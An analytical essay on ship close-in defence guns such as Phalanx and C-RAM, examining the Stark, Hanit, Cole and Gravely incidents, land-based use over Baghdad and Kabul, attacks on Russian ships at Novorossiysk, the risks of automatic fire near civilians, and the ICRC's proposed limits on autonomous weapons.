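Three days after the attack, the captain told reporters that his crew was switching the gun from manual, its usual setting, to automatic when the first missile hit, the Los Angeles Times reported. *Stark Tragedy*, a newspaper column by a retired American colonel (Summers, 1987), also describes the gun as being in "remote-manual". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, the gun was off until 21:08 and then in standby.

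The Navy's finding that the gun stayed in standby throughout is the most reliable account, because the investigators questioned the officers under formal procedures and examined the equipment. They also found that the captain was in his cabin until the first missile hit, although he had told reporters he was in the command centre. He therefore did not see what the crew did with the gun in the minutes before the hit, and may have assumed it was in its usual setting.

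The difference matters less than it seems because the gun's operator was away. Even in manual mode, someone else would have had to respond to the gun's alarm within a few seconds.

### Would automatic mode have saved the Stark?

The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the Navy inquiry's conclusion that Stark's combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without its having to take the first hit. That conclusion covers all of the ship's weapons and decoys, so it does not show that switching the Phalanx to automatic would have been enough.

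The gun may not have been able to point at the missiles. Frigates of this class carry their Phalanx on the hangar roof near the stern, facing aft, so the 60-degree gap in the mount's turning range is centred on the bow. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, at the edge of that gap. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis makes the same point and adds that the gun might have countered both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned side-on. In *No Higher Honor*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, describes the gun as masked and not ready, so that the operator's absence made little difference.

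A 30-degree right turn would have cleared the gun's view, and a fast frigate could probably have made it in about half a minute. There was time to turn even after the first launch, but Stark held the same course from when its radar detected the jet until the second missile hit.

The gun's condition was also doubtful. It had intermittently failed one of its system tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrels' elevation. The captain knew of the problem but did not report it to his superiors, partly because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun still worked in "battle short", a setting that overrides its protective cut-outs. The crew had last test-fired the gun on 22 March, though the maintenance schedule called for monthly firings. Some of them wrongly believed that they could fire it for calibration only in approved gunnery areas. Even so,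 the Los Angeles Times reported that sources close to the investigation had told the Associated Press the gun would have worked if someone had switched it to automatic.

Stopping only one of the missiles would have helped, though sources disagree about how much. The Navy's inquiry found that the first, which did not explode, did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. But the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis attributes the casualties to the second missile.

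On this evidence, automatic mode and a timely turn would have given Stark a reasonable chance, but automatic mode alone might not have helped. The captain disputed the wider finding in a letter described in Associated Press' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He accepted that the watch had shortcomings but wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised".

### Was the captain's reason a good one?

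The captain normally kept the gun in manual to protect friendly aircraft, but automatic mode would not have endangered the Iraqi jet that night. The jet was still about 10 nautical miles away when the first missile hit, and the Phalanx opens fire at about one. The crew had expected the jet to pass four miles away, which was also too far for the gun. Navy Matters argues from this that the officers did not understand the weapon.

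The captain's worry makes more sense as a reason for his usual setting, since Iraqi jets flew over American warships every day. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis counts 330 Iraqi anti-ship missions in the previous nine months, which struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Summers wrote that the captain would have been "derelict" to use automatic among so many friendly aircraft. Navy Matters argues instead that a crew in a war zone should keep the gun in automatic and switch to manual only when an aircraft it has verified as friendly has permission to approach, and accepts that this would occasionally kill a friendly pilot.

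Stark's captain had other options. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the American destroyer Coontz. The crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could aim at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship. None of these steps let a computer decide to fire, and Stark's crew could have taken all of them with the Phalanx in manual.

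### The Hanit and the friendly aircraft

On 14 July 2006, early in Israel's war with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, a cruise missile launched from the shore hit Hanit about ten miles off Lebanon. It struck near the helicopter pad at the stern and killed four sailors. Hanit carried 64 Barak missiles for shooting down other missiles, a Phalanx, and an unusually large supply of decoys.

The Israeli navy gave its first explanation the next day. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry*, an article on the news site Ynet, that the navy had left the ship's automatic interception system off because so many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources said the system would have been on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles.

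A later military investigation found that an officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the ship's commander. Greenberg, in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, adds that one of the main radars for identifying aircraft and missiles had a fault, which the crew had also kept from the commander. The finding about the officer contradicts Polmar's analysis for the U.S. Naval Institute, which blamed the commander for apparently turning off automated systems because of the air traffic. The two Israeli explanations are compatible, since the officer may have switched off the defences because of the aircraft, but the investigation's account means that nobody with full responsibility for the ship had weighed the risk.

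The Jerusalem Post reports that the investigators concluded the crew should have been able to thwart the attack, and says the Barak system could have destroyed the missile. The head of the navy disagreed. Two other ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon, so he argued that it would have hit Hanit even with every system working.

His argument holds if a person had to approve the shot, because Hanit's crew would probably have made the same mistake. It is weaker for a system that fires automatically, since a Phalanx does not check whether an object is a friendly jet. But if trained crews could not tell the missile from a returning jet, a gun ready to shoot the missile might also have shot a jet. The speed limits might have distinguished the two, depending on how fast the jets were flying.

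Public accounts do not give the setting of Hanit's Phalanx. Ships of this class carry the gun near the bow, so it might not have been able to fire at a missile coming from astern. Barak would probably have had a better chance of saving the ship.

The navy had underestimated the chance of an attack. Military intelligence said it had told the navy in 2003 that Hezbollah might have anti-ship missiles. On the morning of the attack an officer raised the possibility again, and senior officers dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

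### The Cole, and a boat that looked like harbour traffic

USS Cole stopped to refuel at Aden, Yemen, on 12 October 2000. Two people in a small boat came alongside and set off a bomb, which killed 17 of the crew and tore a hole about 12 m across in the hull. Perl and O'Rourke (2001) put the repair cost at about $243 million in their briefing for Congress, *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole*.

The Navy first said that the boat had mixed with the craft handling Cole's mooring lines. It later corrected its account to say that the boat had come alone, more than two hours after the ship tied up. The men aboard reportedly waved, and the sailors on deck waved back. The Bangor Daily News asked in an editorial whether Cole should have sunk the boat with its two 20 mm guns (its Phalanx mounts).

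In automatic mode, the guns would almost certainly not have fired at the boat. A boat coming alongside at 10 knots moves at about 5 m/s, which is below the lowest speed limit used as an example earlier. A gun set to accept targets that slow would also have accepted the mooring boats.

An operator could in principle have fired at the boat using the version of Phalanx with an infrared camera, but Cole probably did not have that version. NavWeaps reports that it first went to sea on a frigate in 1999. The Navy did not expect to have it on every Phalanx ship until fiscal 2015, according to *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013).

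The boat would also have passed below the gun's line of fire. If a gun is mounted 15 m above the water and its barrels can dip 25 degrees, it cannot hit a boat closer than about 32 m (15 ÷ tan 25°). At 5 m/s, the boat would have crossed the last 100 m before that point in 20 seconds. An operator would have had to decide in that time that two waving men were attackers and fire across a working harbour.

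The crew could not easily have fired smaller weapons either. Sailors told The Washington Post that the sentries had unloaded guns and could not shoot without permission unless someone shot first (*Sentries on Cole could not have fired*). After the explosion, a senior chief petty officer ordered a sailor who had aimed a machine gun at a second boat to turn it away. Another sailor said the crew would have been in "more trouble for shooting two foreigners than losing 17 American sailors". A retired admiral told the Bangor Daily News that, for all the crew knew, the boat could have been carrying the Yemeni president's family.

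The ship's security plan had 62 protective measures, some of which the crew skipped. The Navy's investigation found that at least 11 of the skipped measures, including identifying small craft as they approached, might have prevented the attack or reduced the harm, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001). But the admiral who reviewed the investigation concluded that even perfect use of every required measure would not have stopped the attack, and the head of the Navy agreed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Navy Announces Results of its Investigation on USS Cole* (2001).

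After the attack on USS Cole, the Navy expanded its training in protecting ships and qualified more sailors on hand-operated machine guns for use against small boats and low, slow aircraft, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Cole (DDG-67)*. A sailor with a machine gun can shout, wave a boat off and fire a warning shot. The attack therefore supports having better sentries in port, but gives almost no reason to keep guns in automatic mode there.

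### The Gravely

The destroyer Gravely showed that the gun can stop a missile when a crew has it ready. At about 11:30 pm on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and Gravely shot it down without damage or injuries, according to CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the region. CENTCOM's statement does not name the weapon, but *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that a senior defence official later confirmed it was the Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship. The official would not say why the ship had not destroyed it farther out with a longer-range missile.

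No public source gives the gun's mode. The Navy refused to discuss the engagement, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). Estimates by Schuster, the former captain quoted by Lendon, allow a rough inference. He thought the missile was flying at 600 mph (268 m/s) and that the gun destroyed it about four seconds before it would have hit the ship. He also estimated that the gun fired for two to three seconds, so the first shot would have come six to seven seconds before impact, when the missile was 1.6 to 1.9 km away. If the gun was ready to fire at 2 km, the delay was 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

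An operator ready to press the button could have responded that quickly, but automatic fire fits the timing better. Schuster's figures are estimates from outside the Navy, and a small change in any of them would alter the result.

Unlike Stark's crew, Gravely's also had the advantage of expecting missiles, because the Houthis had been firing at ships for more than three months.

### Comparing the two risks

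If only deaths count, automatic mode is worth using when a captain can expect it to prevent more deaths than it causes. The expected number prevented is the chance of an attack, multiplied by the extra chance that automatic fire would stop it and by the number of people a hit would kill. The expected number caused is the chance that the gun fires at the wrong thing, multiplied by the number of people that mistake would kill.

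The attack on the Stark allows a rough estimate of the first product. Summers says the American force in the Gulf was about seven small warships, none of which had been attacked there before. If the force had been that size since the Iran–Iraq war began in September 1980, its ships had spent about 17,000 ship-days in the Gulf by May 1987, with one attack. If automatic mode would have had a 50% chance of saving the 37 who died, its benefit was about 0.0011 lives per ship-day (37 × 0.5 ÷ 17,000).

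At that rate, automatic mode would have taken as many lives as it saved if it shot down a two-seat friendly jet once in about 1,800 ship-days, or five years of continuous patrol by one ship. For an airliner with 290 people aboard, as on Iran Air Flight 655, the figure is once in about 730 years. Nobody can check the real error rate against these figures, because navies do not publish how long their guns spend in automatic. This is partly why Summers and Navy Matters reached opposite conclusions about the same setting.

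The risk of attack also varies widely from day to day around the average. Shortly before the attack, the American command in the Gulf had told its ships to expect more Iraqi attack flights in the central Gulf over the next two weeks, and Stark's captain had attended an intelligence briefing on 16 May. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 1,000, automatic mode was worth 17 times as much as on an average day. This is a reason to change the mode as the threat changes rather than keep the same one for a whole deployment.

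Both products change when a ship is in port. The figures in the table are invented, except for the chance of attack in the first row, which is the Gulf estimate, rounded. The last two columns give expected deaths over a million days in automatic mode.

| Situation | Chance of missile attack per day | Lives saved per attack | Chance of a wrong shot per day | Deaths per wrong shot | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused |
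|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol near a war | 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Quiet home port | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Port after a warning, airport open | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Port after a warning, airport closed | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10 |

The gun saves fewer lives per attack in port because part of the crew is ashore, buildings may block its radar, and a moored ship cannot turn to bring the gun to bear, as the Stark could have done. Mistaken shots are more likely because more aircraft pass close by, and they are more harmful because they may hit an airliner or the town.

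In the quiet home port, leaving the gun in automatic mode does more harm than good, even if a wrong shot is a thousand times less likely than the table assumes. After a warning, the good far outweighs the harm, and closing the airport removes most of the harm that remains. These results compare automatic mode with a gun that is off. If an alert operator could stop most slow missiles in manual mode, automatic mode would add much less protection against them.

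The chance of an attack matters most in these calculations, and people had misjudged it before each of the three ships was hit. Stark's officers knew that Iraqi aircraft had made hundreds of flights without attacking American warships, and Hanit's crew believed Hezbollah had no anti-ship missiles. American ships had made about 30 stops at Aden since January 1999, according to Perl and O'Rourke. During one of those stops, in January 2000, attackers tried to bomb another destroyer, but their overloaded boat sank. The Navy learned of the attempt only after the attack on Cole.

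A home port is usually much safer than any of those places, but Russian crews have been attacked at their berths. A navy that empties its guns in port needs enough warning to reload them, which could take several hours under the strictest American posture. None of these three crews received a specific warning of the attack.

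## What has happened when such weapons fired over towns?

The United States sent a land-based version of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 and has since fired it repeatedly over Baghdad. Its troops also fired one at rockets over Kabul in 2021. In 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian warships several times at their berths in Novorossiysk, a Black Sea port city. Rockets, drones and debris killed and injured civilians in Baghdad and Novorossiysk. The only public evidence that a Phalanx's own shells hurt anyone is one disputed report from Baghdad, and it is unclear whether the automatic guns on the Russian ships fired.

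### How the Army adapted the gun

C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a network of radars, alarms and guns that protects a base from short-range bombardment. American commanders in Iraq asked for it in June 2004. The first gun reached a base there in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 assessment by the Pentagon's test office. The gun, also called Centurion, is a Block 1B Phalanx on a trailer with its own generator. According to the manufacturer's slides by Martin, the mount shares 99.9% of its hardware with the Navy's version, so most of the changes are in the ammunition and the network around the gun.

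A ship's Phalanx normally fires solid darts, which Martin warns "could be lethal" if used on land. The land version fires the M940, an explosive shell that destroys itself in flight if it misses. The shells self-destruct at a certain altitude according to Kenney (2012) in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, an Army news story, but at a certain distance from the gun according to Rogoway (2020) in *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets*.

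The shell's charge probably goes off after a set time. Northrop Grumman's *20mm X 102mm Suite of Ammunition* (2023), a manufacturer's brochure, lists a muzzle velocity of 1,021 m/s and a tracer, the burning compound that makes a shell visible, that lasts at least 3.8 seconds. In many shells of this type, the tracer sets off the charge when it burns out. In 3.8 seconds the shell would travel 3.9 km without air resistance, but perhaps only 2 km with it. A circle with a radius of 2 km covers about 13 square km, compared with 95 square km for a circle with a radius of 5.5 km, the distance the darts fly.

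Shells that self-destruct when their tracer burns out protect people less when the gun fires low, because they can hit a building first. Mortar bombs come down steeply, so a gun on land can fire at them over the rooftops, but a ship's gun has to fire low to hit a missile just above the water.

The shells also leave debris. A burst of 300, each weighing 105 g, sends up about 32 kg of metal and explosive. Small pieces do little harm because a 5 g fragment falls at very roughly 30 m/s with about 2 joules of energy, far below the 80 joules that can incapacitate a person. A shell that fails to explode is more dangerous. The failure rate is not public, but at 1% the same burst would drop three live shells. Martin claims in one slide that the M940 "eliminates" collateral damage, but makes the more plausible claim in his conclusions that self-destructing ammunition "reduces" it.

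Since the mounts are nearly identical, a ship could presumably load the same shells before entering port. The ship would then be less protected against missiles because, as Rogoway explains, the darts reach farther and destroy targets faster. No navy appears to have said it makes this switch.

### Other radars, clear airspace and a person's order

A ship's Phalanx can work alone, but in Iraq the Army linked the gun to radars that detect a rocket or mortar bomb soon after launch and calculate where it will land. According to Rogoway, the gun's software is also different, and whether the gun tries to shoot down a projectile can depend on whether it threatens the defended area. This test is much narrower than the one on a ship. Once its motor has burned out, a rocket falls along a predictable curve that an airliner would not follow.

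The network also tracks aircraft. A diagram by the programme's head of testing, in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009), shows the command system sending the gun aircraft tracks and a "fire permit". *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reports the programme's director as saying that the system had automatically aborted some engagements because the shells might have endangered friendly aircraft. He did not say how many. The danger he described was that an aircraft might fly into the stream of shells. A ship's gun firing in port could create the same danger, even if it never mistook an airliner for a missile.

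Crews can reprogram the no-engage sectors in Martin's slides as conditions change, but the directions they blocked in Baghdad are not public. The slides also call for at least two guns at each site, which together cover every direction.

*Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010), an Army story about the large American base beside Baghdad's airport, gives the fullest account of who decided to fire. Soldiers in an operations centre fired the guns remotely and had between 3 and 30 seconds to react to an attack. If the airspace was clear and the track matched the known pattern of a rocket or mortar bomb, the battle captain, the officer in charge, ordered them to fire. Kenney also describes a human operator who certifies the target.

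The outside radars make this approval more practical because the crew can start checking the track and the airspace as soon as the radars detect the launch. A rocket falling at 300 m/s crosses the last 1.6 km to the gun in about 5 seconds, which leaves little time for a decision. The crew can make a real check in 30 seconds, but can hardly do more than react by reflex in 3.

The equipment can operate without approval, since Martin lists autonomous operation as one of its settings. No public source shows whether crews in Iraq used that setting. In 2006 the Pentagon's test office found that units were relying on ad hoc tactics they had worked out during demonstrations and in Iraq, so the 2010 procedure may not have applied from the start.

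Supervising the guns took many people. Hiatt reports that 60 soldiers and 55 sailors ran the equipment at the base, and that an armed sailor stood by each gun 24 hours a day. A warship's duty section in its home port would struggle to staff a similar watch.

### How many rockets did the guns stop?

The first interception came in March 2006, ten months after the first gun arrived. Bloodsworth describes it as the first in combat by any Phalanx, on land or at sea. Crews made their hundredth interception in late March 2008, according to Rider. By 2012 the total had passed 130, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM) Joint Intercept Capability* (2012), an article in the Army journal *Fires*.

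These totals are small compared with the number of attacks. Rider counts more than 1,500 warnings in roughly the time it took to make the first 100 interceptions, or about one interception for every 15 warnings. Fires reports 24 interceptions and more than 589 warnings for a later task force, or about one for every 25.

Neither figure is a success rate, because in most attacks the guns may have had no chance to fire. In March 2009, according to Bloodsworth, 15 bases had the warning system and only three had guns. Fires adds that incoming rounds often passed outside the area a gun could cover. Rogoway puts the radius of that area at under about a mile. He has heard success rates of 60% to 80% but does not name a source.

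The Army probably knows the real rate. Bloodsworth describes a team that analysed every attack, including the failures, and sent its data home over classified links. But Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that in 2020 Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the guns after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation data existed. This is hard to reconcile with the six major demonstrations Rider reports. The Pentagon may have meant that nobody had tested the gun's ability to defend a whole airfield, which is what Taiwan wanted it to do.

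Fires credits the alarms with saving more lives than the guns. The alarms gave people up to 15 seconds to lie flat or get into a bunker, and they covered many more places than the guns did. An alarm system at a naval base would offer the same benefit without firing anything over the town.

### What fell on Baghdad

One Saturday in July 2020, people across Baghdad heard muffled blasts as the American embassy apparently test-fired a newly installed C-RAM, according to Dawn's *Rockets target US military, diplomatic installations in Iraq*. That night someone fired a rocket at the Green Zone, the fortified district in central Baghdad where the embassy stands. The rocket landed beside a house and injured a child in the head.

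Accounts differ on whether the gun hit this rocket. Iraqi officials quoted in AP's *Rocket fired toward US Embassy in Iraq injures child* said only that the C-RAM may have tried to intercept it. Plank's *US Baghdad Embassy's air defense system tested by attack hours after installation* cites a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that the embassy's defences intercepted the rocket and that it fell near protesters by a bridge into the Green Zone. If the second account is right, the interception may have moved the danger from the embassy to people outside it. If the gun missed or did not fire, the rocket missed its target on its own.

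On 17 November 2020, attackers fired seven rockets towards the embassy. Rogoway reports that some of them killed a child and wounded other civilians outside the Green Zone, while a few landed inside. The gun fired that night, but no public evidence connects it to the child's death or the other injuries.

By 2026 the attackers were also using drones, which are harder to handle safely. A drone does not follow a rocket's predictable curve and can fly at the speed of a light aircraft, so people have to do more of the identification. According to CENTCOM, when two drones attacked Al Asad air base in western Iraq in June 2021, one C-RAM fired at the first drone, and the crew of another C-RAM heard the order "Prepare to engage" over the radio.

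On 17 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, at least three drones flew at the US embassy in Baghdad. C-RAM reportedly shot down two, and a third fell burning inside the compound, according to SOFX's *C-RAM Air Defense Intercepts Rockets and Drones at U.S. Embassy in Baghdad* (2026).

On 30 March, falling debris injured at least two people and damaged three cars in Al-Shaljiya, a district near the Green Zone. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, collected 16 local reports of the incident. According to most, the debris came from a drone that air defences had shot down. A police official said the defences were Iraqi. One Facebook news account instead blamed projectiles from the embassy's defence systems. Airwars graded the incident "contested".

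That Facebook post is the disputed evidence that American shells hurt someone. It does not name the weapon, and it contradicts the police. But a resident hit by a small piece of metal would have trouble telling whether it came from a drone or a shell, so the small number of such reports does not prove that the shells are harmless.

The attacks have continued. On 27 October 2026, Mahmoud (2026), in *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad*, reported that defenders had shot down a drone near the Green Zone. Haberler's *Bağdat'ta ABD Büyükelçiliği hava savunması Yeşil Bölge yakınında 2 İHA'yı düşürdü* (2026), a Turkish report on the same day's attack, says that the US embassy shot down two drones and that the wreckage was at two sites.

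Wreckage can kill after it lands. Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026) reports that an American service member died and another was wounded in northern Iraq in July 2026, during a controlled detonation of explosives from a downed Iranian drone. It also reports that Erbil's airport briefly suspended flights during a wave of attacks three days later. Suspending flights requires warning and someone ashore with the authority to order it.

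### Kabul, 30 August 2021

Officials rarely account for every rocket, but they did after an attack on Kabul's airport. Attackers launched five rockets from a car as American forces were completing their withdrawal, according to the Pentagon briefing in CNN's *Car Used as Improvised Launcher in Rocket Attack on Airport* (2021). Three landed outside the airfield. Of the two that threatened it, the C-RAM gun stopped one, and the other landed inside the perimeter without harming anyone.

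The general who gave the briefing said that the three rockets that landed outside the airport had no effect. But WHYY's *Rockets fired at Kabul airport amid U.S. withdrawal hit homes*, an Associated Press report, cites witnesses who said that rockets struck apartment blocks about 3 km from the airport. That is well beyond the mile or so that the gun can defend, so the gun probably did not cause these rockets to miss the airport.

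Some residents also reported falling shrapnel, and a Taliban official knew of no Afghan casualties, according to The Week's *U.S. Kabul evacuation continues 'uninterrupted' amid apparently failed rocket attack*. Nobody seems to have published an examination of the fragments. Transport planes kept using the runway that day, at one point taking off about every 20 minutes, so American forces relied on the gun at a working airport without hitting an aircraft. They controlled the airport and its flights, while a ship's captain has no such control over a commercial harbour.

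### Russian warships under attack at their berths

Novorossiysk became the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet after Ukrainian attacks drove most of the fleet's ships out of Crimea. The naval base is close to the city and shares the harbour with oil and grain terminals. The table lists four attacks in 2026. Most of the claims about ships come from Ukraine, and most of those about civilians come from Russian officials.

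| Date | Reported hits on warships | Reported harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Frigate Admiral Essen | Several residential buildings damaged, three people in hospital |
| 6 April | Frigate Admiral Makarov | A residential building hit, at least eight people injured |
| 12 August | Admiral Essen, Admiral Makarov, a missile ship and a patrol ship | 21 residential buildings damaged in the city; two people killed and 13 wounded across the region |
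| 9 September | Admiral Essen | Not stated |

The Moscow Times reported that two women and a man were injured inside their home in the March attack, and that officials blamed fragments of downed drones. Airports at Krasnodar, Sochi and Gelendzhik delayed or cancelled dozens of flights.

The attack of 6 April is the clearest case of a warship defending itself at a berth. The frigate Admiral Makarov reportedly fired its air-defence missiles, but a drone still hit it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Strikes Frigate and Oil Terminal in Massive Attack on Novorossiysk* (2026). Images appear to show some damage and the crew on deck. Russia claimed to have shot down nearly 150 drones over three hours.

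On 12 August Ukraine attacked Novorossiysk with jet-powered drones, Neptune anti-ship missiles and explosive boats. Bystanders filmed intense air-defence fire, but the attack still hit four warships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Confirms Hits on Four Russian Warships at Novorossiysk* (2026). Satellite images suggested that none of them was burning or sinking afterwards. The air-defence fire may have prevented worse damage, but the published evidence doesn't show how many weapons were stopped or which defences stopped them.

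The people killed in this attack included an eight-year-old child. The regional governor said that debris from the attack had damaged 21 residential buildings and four businesses in the city, while the mayor counted six residential buildings, a commercial building and a construction site. Euromaidan Press' *Sea drones, jet drones, and Neptune missiles hit one Russian port* (2026) reports both counts without explaining the difference. The two men may just have spoken at different times.

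The Ukrainian navy claimed that a Neptune missile hit Admiral Essen on 9 September, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Claims Missile Strike on Russian Navy Frigate*. hromadske's *Ukraine says drones hit Russian Kalibr missile carrier Admiral Essen in Novorossiysk* reported that Ukrainian military intelligence separately said drones had started a fire on the ship's superstructure. Videos again showed heavy air-defence fire.

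### What hit the houses?

Russian officials mostly blame falling drones for the damage. This is plausible, because a drone shot down over a city can hit buildings with its explosives still on board. But the explanation also suits the officials, because it makes Ukraine responsible and implies that the defences worked.

Analysts have given good reasons to doubt such official accounts before. In January 2026 something hit a block of flats in Novaya Adygea, a town roughly 100 km from Novorossiysk, and injured at least 13 people. The regional head blamed a Ukrainian drone. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *‘Ukrainian’ strike on town in North Caucasus was actually stray Russian missile*, the Russian news channel Astra and the military analyst Ruslan Leviev concluded from video that the object was a Russian anti-aircraft missile. It came from the south, although Ukraine lies to the north-west,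 and left a white smoke trail. Leviev said that drones and cruise missiles do not leave such a trail in flight, but the solid-fuel missiles of Russia's land-based S-300 and S-400 systems do.

The same method would be less useful in Novorossiysk. A smoke trail could show that a Russian missile had hit a building, but not whether it came from a frigate or a battery ashore, because both fire air-defence missiles that burn solid fuel.

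Some damage may also have come from direct hits. After the April attack, the governor said that Ukraine had struck a residential building and did not mention debris. In August, according to Astra, a strike damaged a school near the warships' berths, and a café burned across the road from the entrance to the naval base. Both places are close enough to the ships to have been hit by a Ukrainian weapon that missed its target, a damaged drone that fell short, or a shell from one of the ships. The cause is unknown in each case.

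Investigators could probably tell these causes apart by examining the metal fragments, because pieces of a 30 mm shell look different from pieces of a drone's engine or a missile's casing. No such examination has been published, so none of the deaths or injuries in Novorossiysk can count as evidence for or against automatic ship guns.

### Did the ships' guns fire?

Frigates of Admiral Makarov's class carry two AK-630 guns, the Soviet-designed equivalent of Phalanx. Their crews had good reason to fire them, and the videos of heavy fire are consistent with their having done so. However, the published descriptions do not distinguish the ships' guns from guns ashore or specify which mode any weapon was in.

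If the report about Admiral Makarov's missiles is right, at least one navy keeps some of its ships' weapons loaded and crewed in port in wartime. This is the opposite of the strictest American posture. No navy appears to have announced that it keeps its automatic guns ready at the pier.

The crews in Novorossiysk might not have needed to leave those guns in automatic mode all day. Euromaidan Press puts the port more than 350 km from the front line. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 m/s takes almost two hours to cover that distance, and a missile at 300 m/s takes about 19 minutes. If someone detects the launch and passes on a warning, a crew whose gun is already loaded has time to reach its stations and change the mode. Nineteen minutes would be too short for a ship that needs several hours to put back its ammunition and firing devices.

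### Other ways to defend a ship in port

A base can protect its ships without relying on their automatic guns, although most of the alternatives create dangers of their own.

| Defence | Main use in port | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Missile batteries ashore | Drones and missiles, before they reach the harbour | Stray missiles and wreckage |
| Jamming | Drones that need radio or satellite signals | Drones crash unpredictably, and civil navigation suffers |
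| Floating barriers | Boats on the surface | Very little |
| Nets over a ship or berth | Small drones | An explosion close to the ship |
| Lasers | Drones in clear weather | Wreckage and injury to pilots' eyes |
| Guns that a person fires | Boats and slow drones | Shells that miss |

Batteries ashore are most useful when they can hit an attacker over the sea. Of the 172 drones that Russia claimed to have shot down on the night of the March attack, 67 were over the Black Sea and 66 over the region that includes Novorossiysk, according to The Moscow Times. Wreckage from the drones shot down over the region could fall on houses instead of into the water. The batteries are also targets, and Ukraine's president said the August attack had hit air-defence positions.

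Defense Industry Daily reports that Taiwan took a Phalanx automatic gun from an old destroyer and put it on a mountain to guard a radar station. Unlike a ship's crew, the crew of a fixed gun can work out once which directions contain houses or flight paths and permanently block the gun from firing that way.

Jamming and barriers use no bullets, but each works against only some attackers. A drone that steers by a stored map or a camera can keep flying despite jamming. A floating barrier might have stopped the boat that attacked the Cole, or at least made its crew's intentions obvious, but it cannot stop a missile.

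Lasers could reduce the danger from missed shots because a beam does not fall back to the ground, although a drone disabled by a laser still does. Raytheon studied a laser with about three times the gun's effective range and expected it to raise fewer concerns about civilian casualties, according to Defense Industry Daily. Fog weakens the beam, and the company would probably have needed a more powerful laser to stop every kind of target.

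The U.S. Navy has been adding guns for use against drones. *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that at least one destroyer now carries the Mk 38 Mod 4, which combines a 30 mm cannon with a heavy machine gun. On earlier versions of the Mk 38, a sailor at a console aims and fires the gun.

A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover 2 km, which gives an alert operator time to look at it through a camera. But if ten drones come into range together, one operator has only 4 seconds for each. Russian officials counted several hundred drones over the Novorossiysk region in the August attack.

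## What does the practice show about automated targeting near people?

People who disagree about autonomous weapons cite ship-defence guns to support opposite conclusions. The Red Cross treats the limits on them as a model for a treaty. A former Pentagon official sees them as proof that commanders already control such weapons well, while two academics see them as a sign of how little human control has come to mean. We may also learn little about modern AI from these guns, because they are old and follow fixed rules.

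Disabling the guns in port also prevents accidents unrelated to automatic targeting, so it is weaker evidence for any of these views than it first appears. Better evidence comes from the decision of the Stark's captain to keep his gun in manual to protect friendly aircraft, and from the cases in which automatic weapons hit the wrong thing.

### Keeping automatic fire away from civilians

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to limit where armed forces may use autonomous weapons. Its position paper (ICRC, 2021) uses roughly the usual definition of these weapons and stresses that the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Neither ban would probably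 cover Phalanx in automatic mode, because it aims at objects and follows known rules.

The ICRC would still restrict it, with limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and a requirement for human supervision. The ICRC also proposes confining autonomous weapons to "situations where civilians or civilian objects are not present".

The ICRC begins its case for that limit with two risks to civilians. A civilian vehicle may itself trigger the weapon, or civilians may be near a genuine target. Commanders can manage both risks on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, or in an area they can fence off or ban aircraft from, but not easily in a town. Both risks exist in a harbour, where the gun might classify an airliner as a threat and its bullets can land in the streets. Limiting where a weapon can be used also suits fast weapons, because a captain can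 apply the limit hours ahead, regardless of how good the software is.

The ICRC lists warships' air defences among the autonomous weapons already in use, and reports that most such weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to UN talks that August, describes the proposed limits as in line with current military practice. In a paper from March, the ICRC (2026) repeats the condition about civilians almost word for word. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published in June, adds that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

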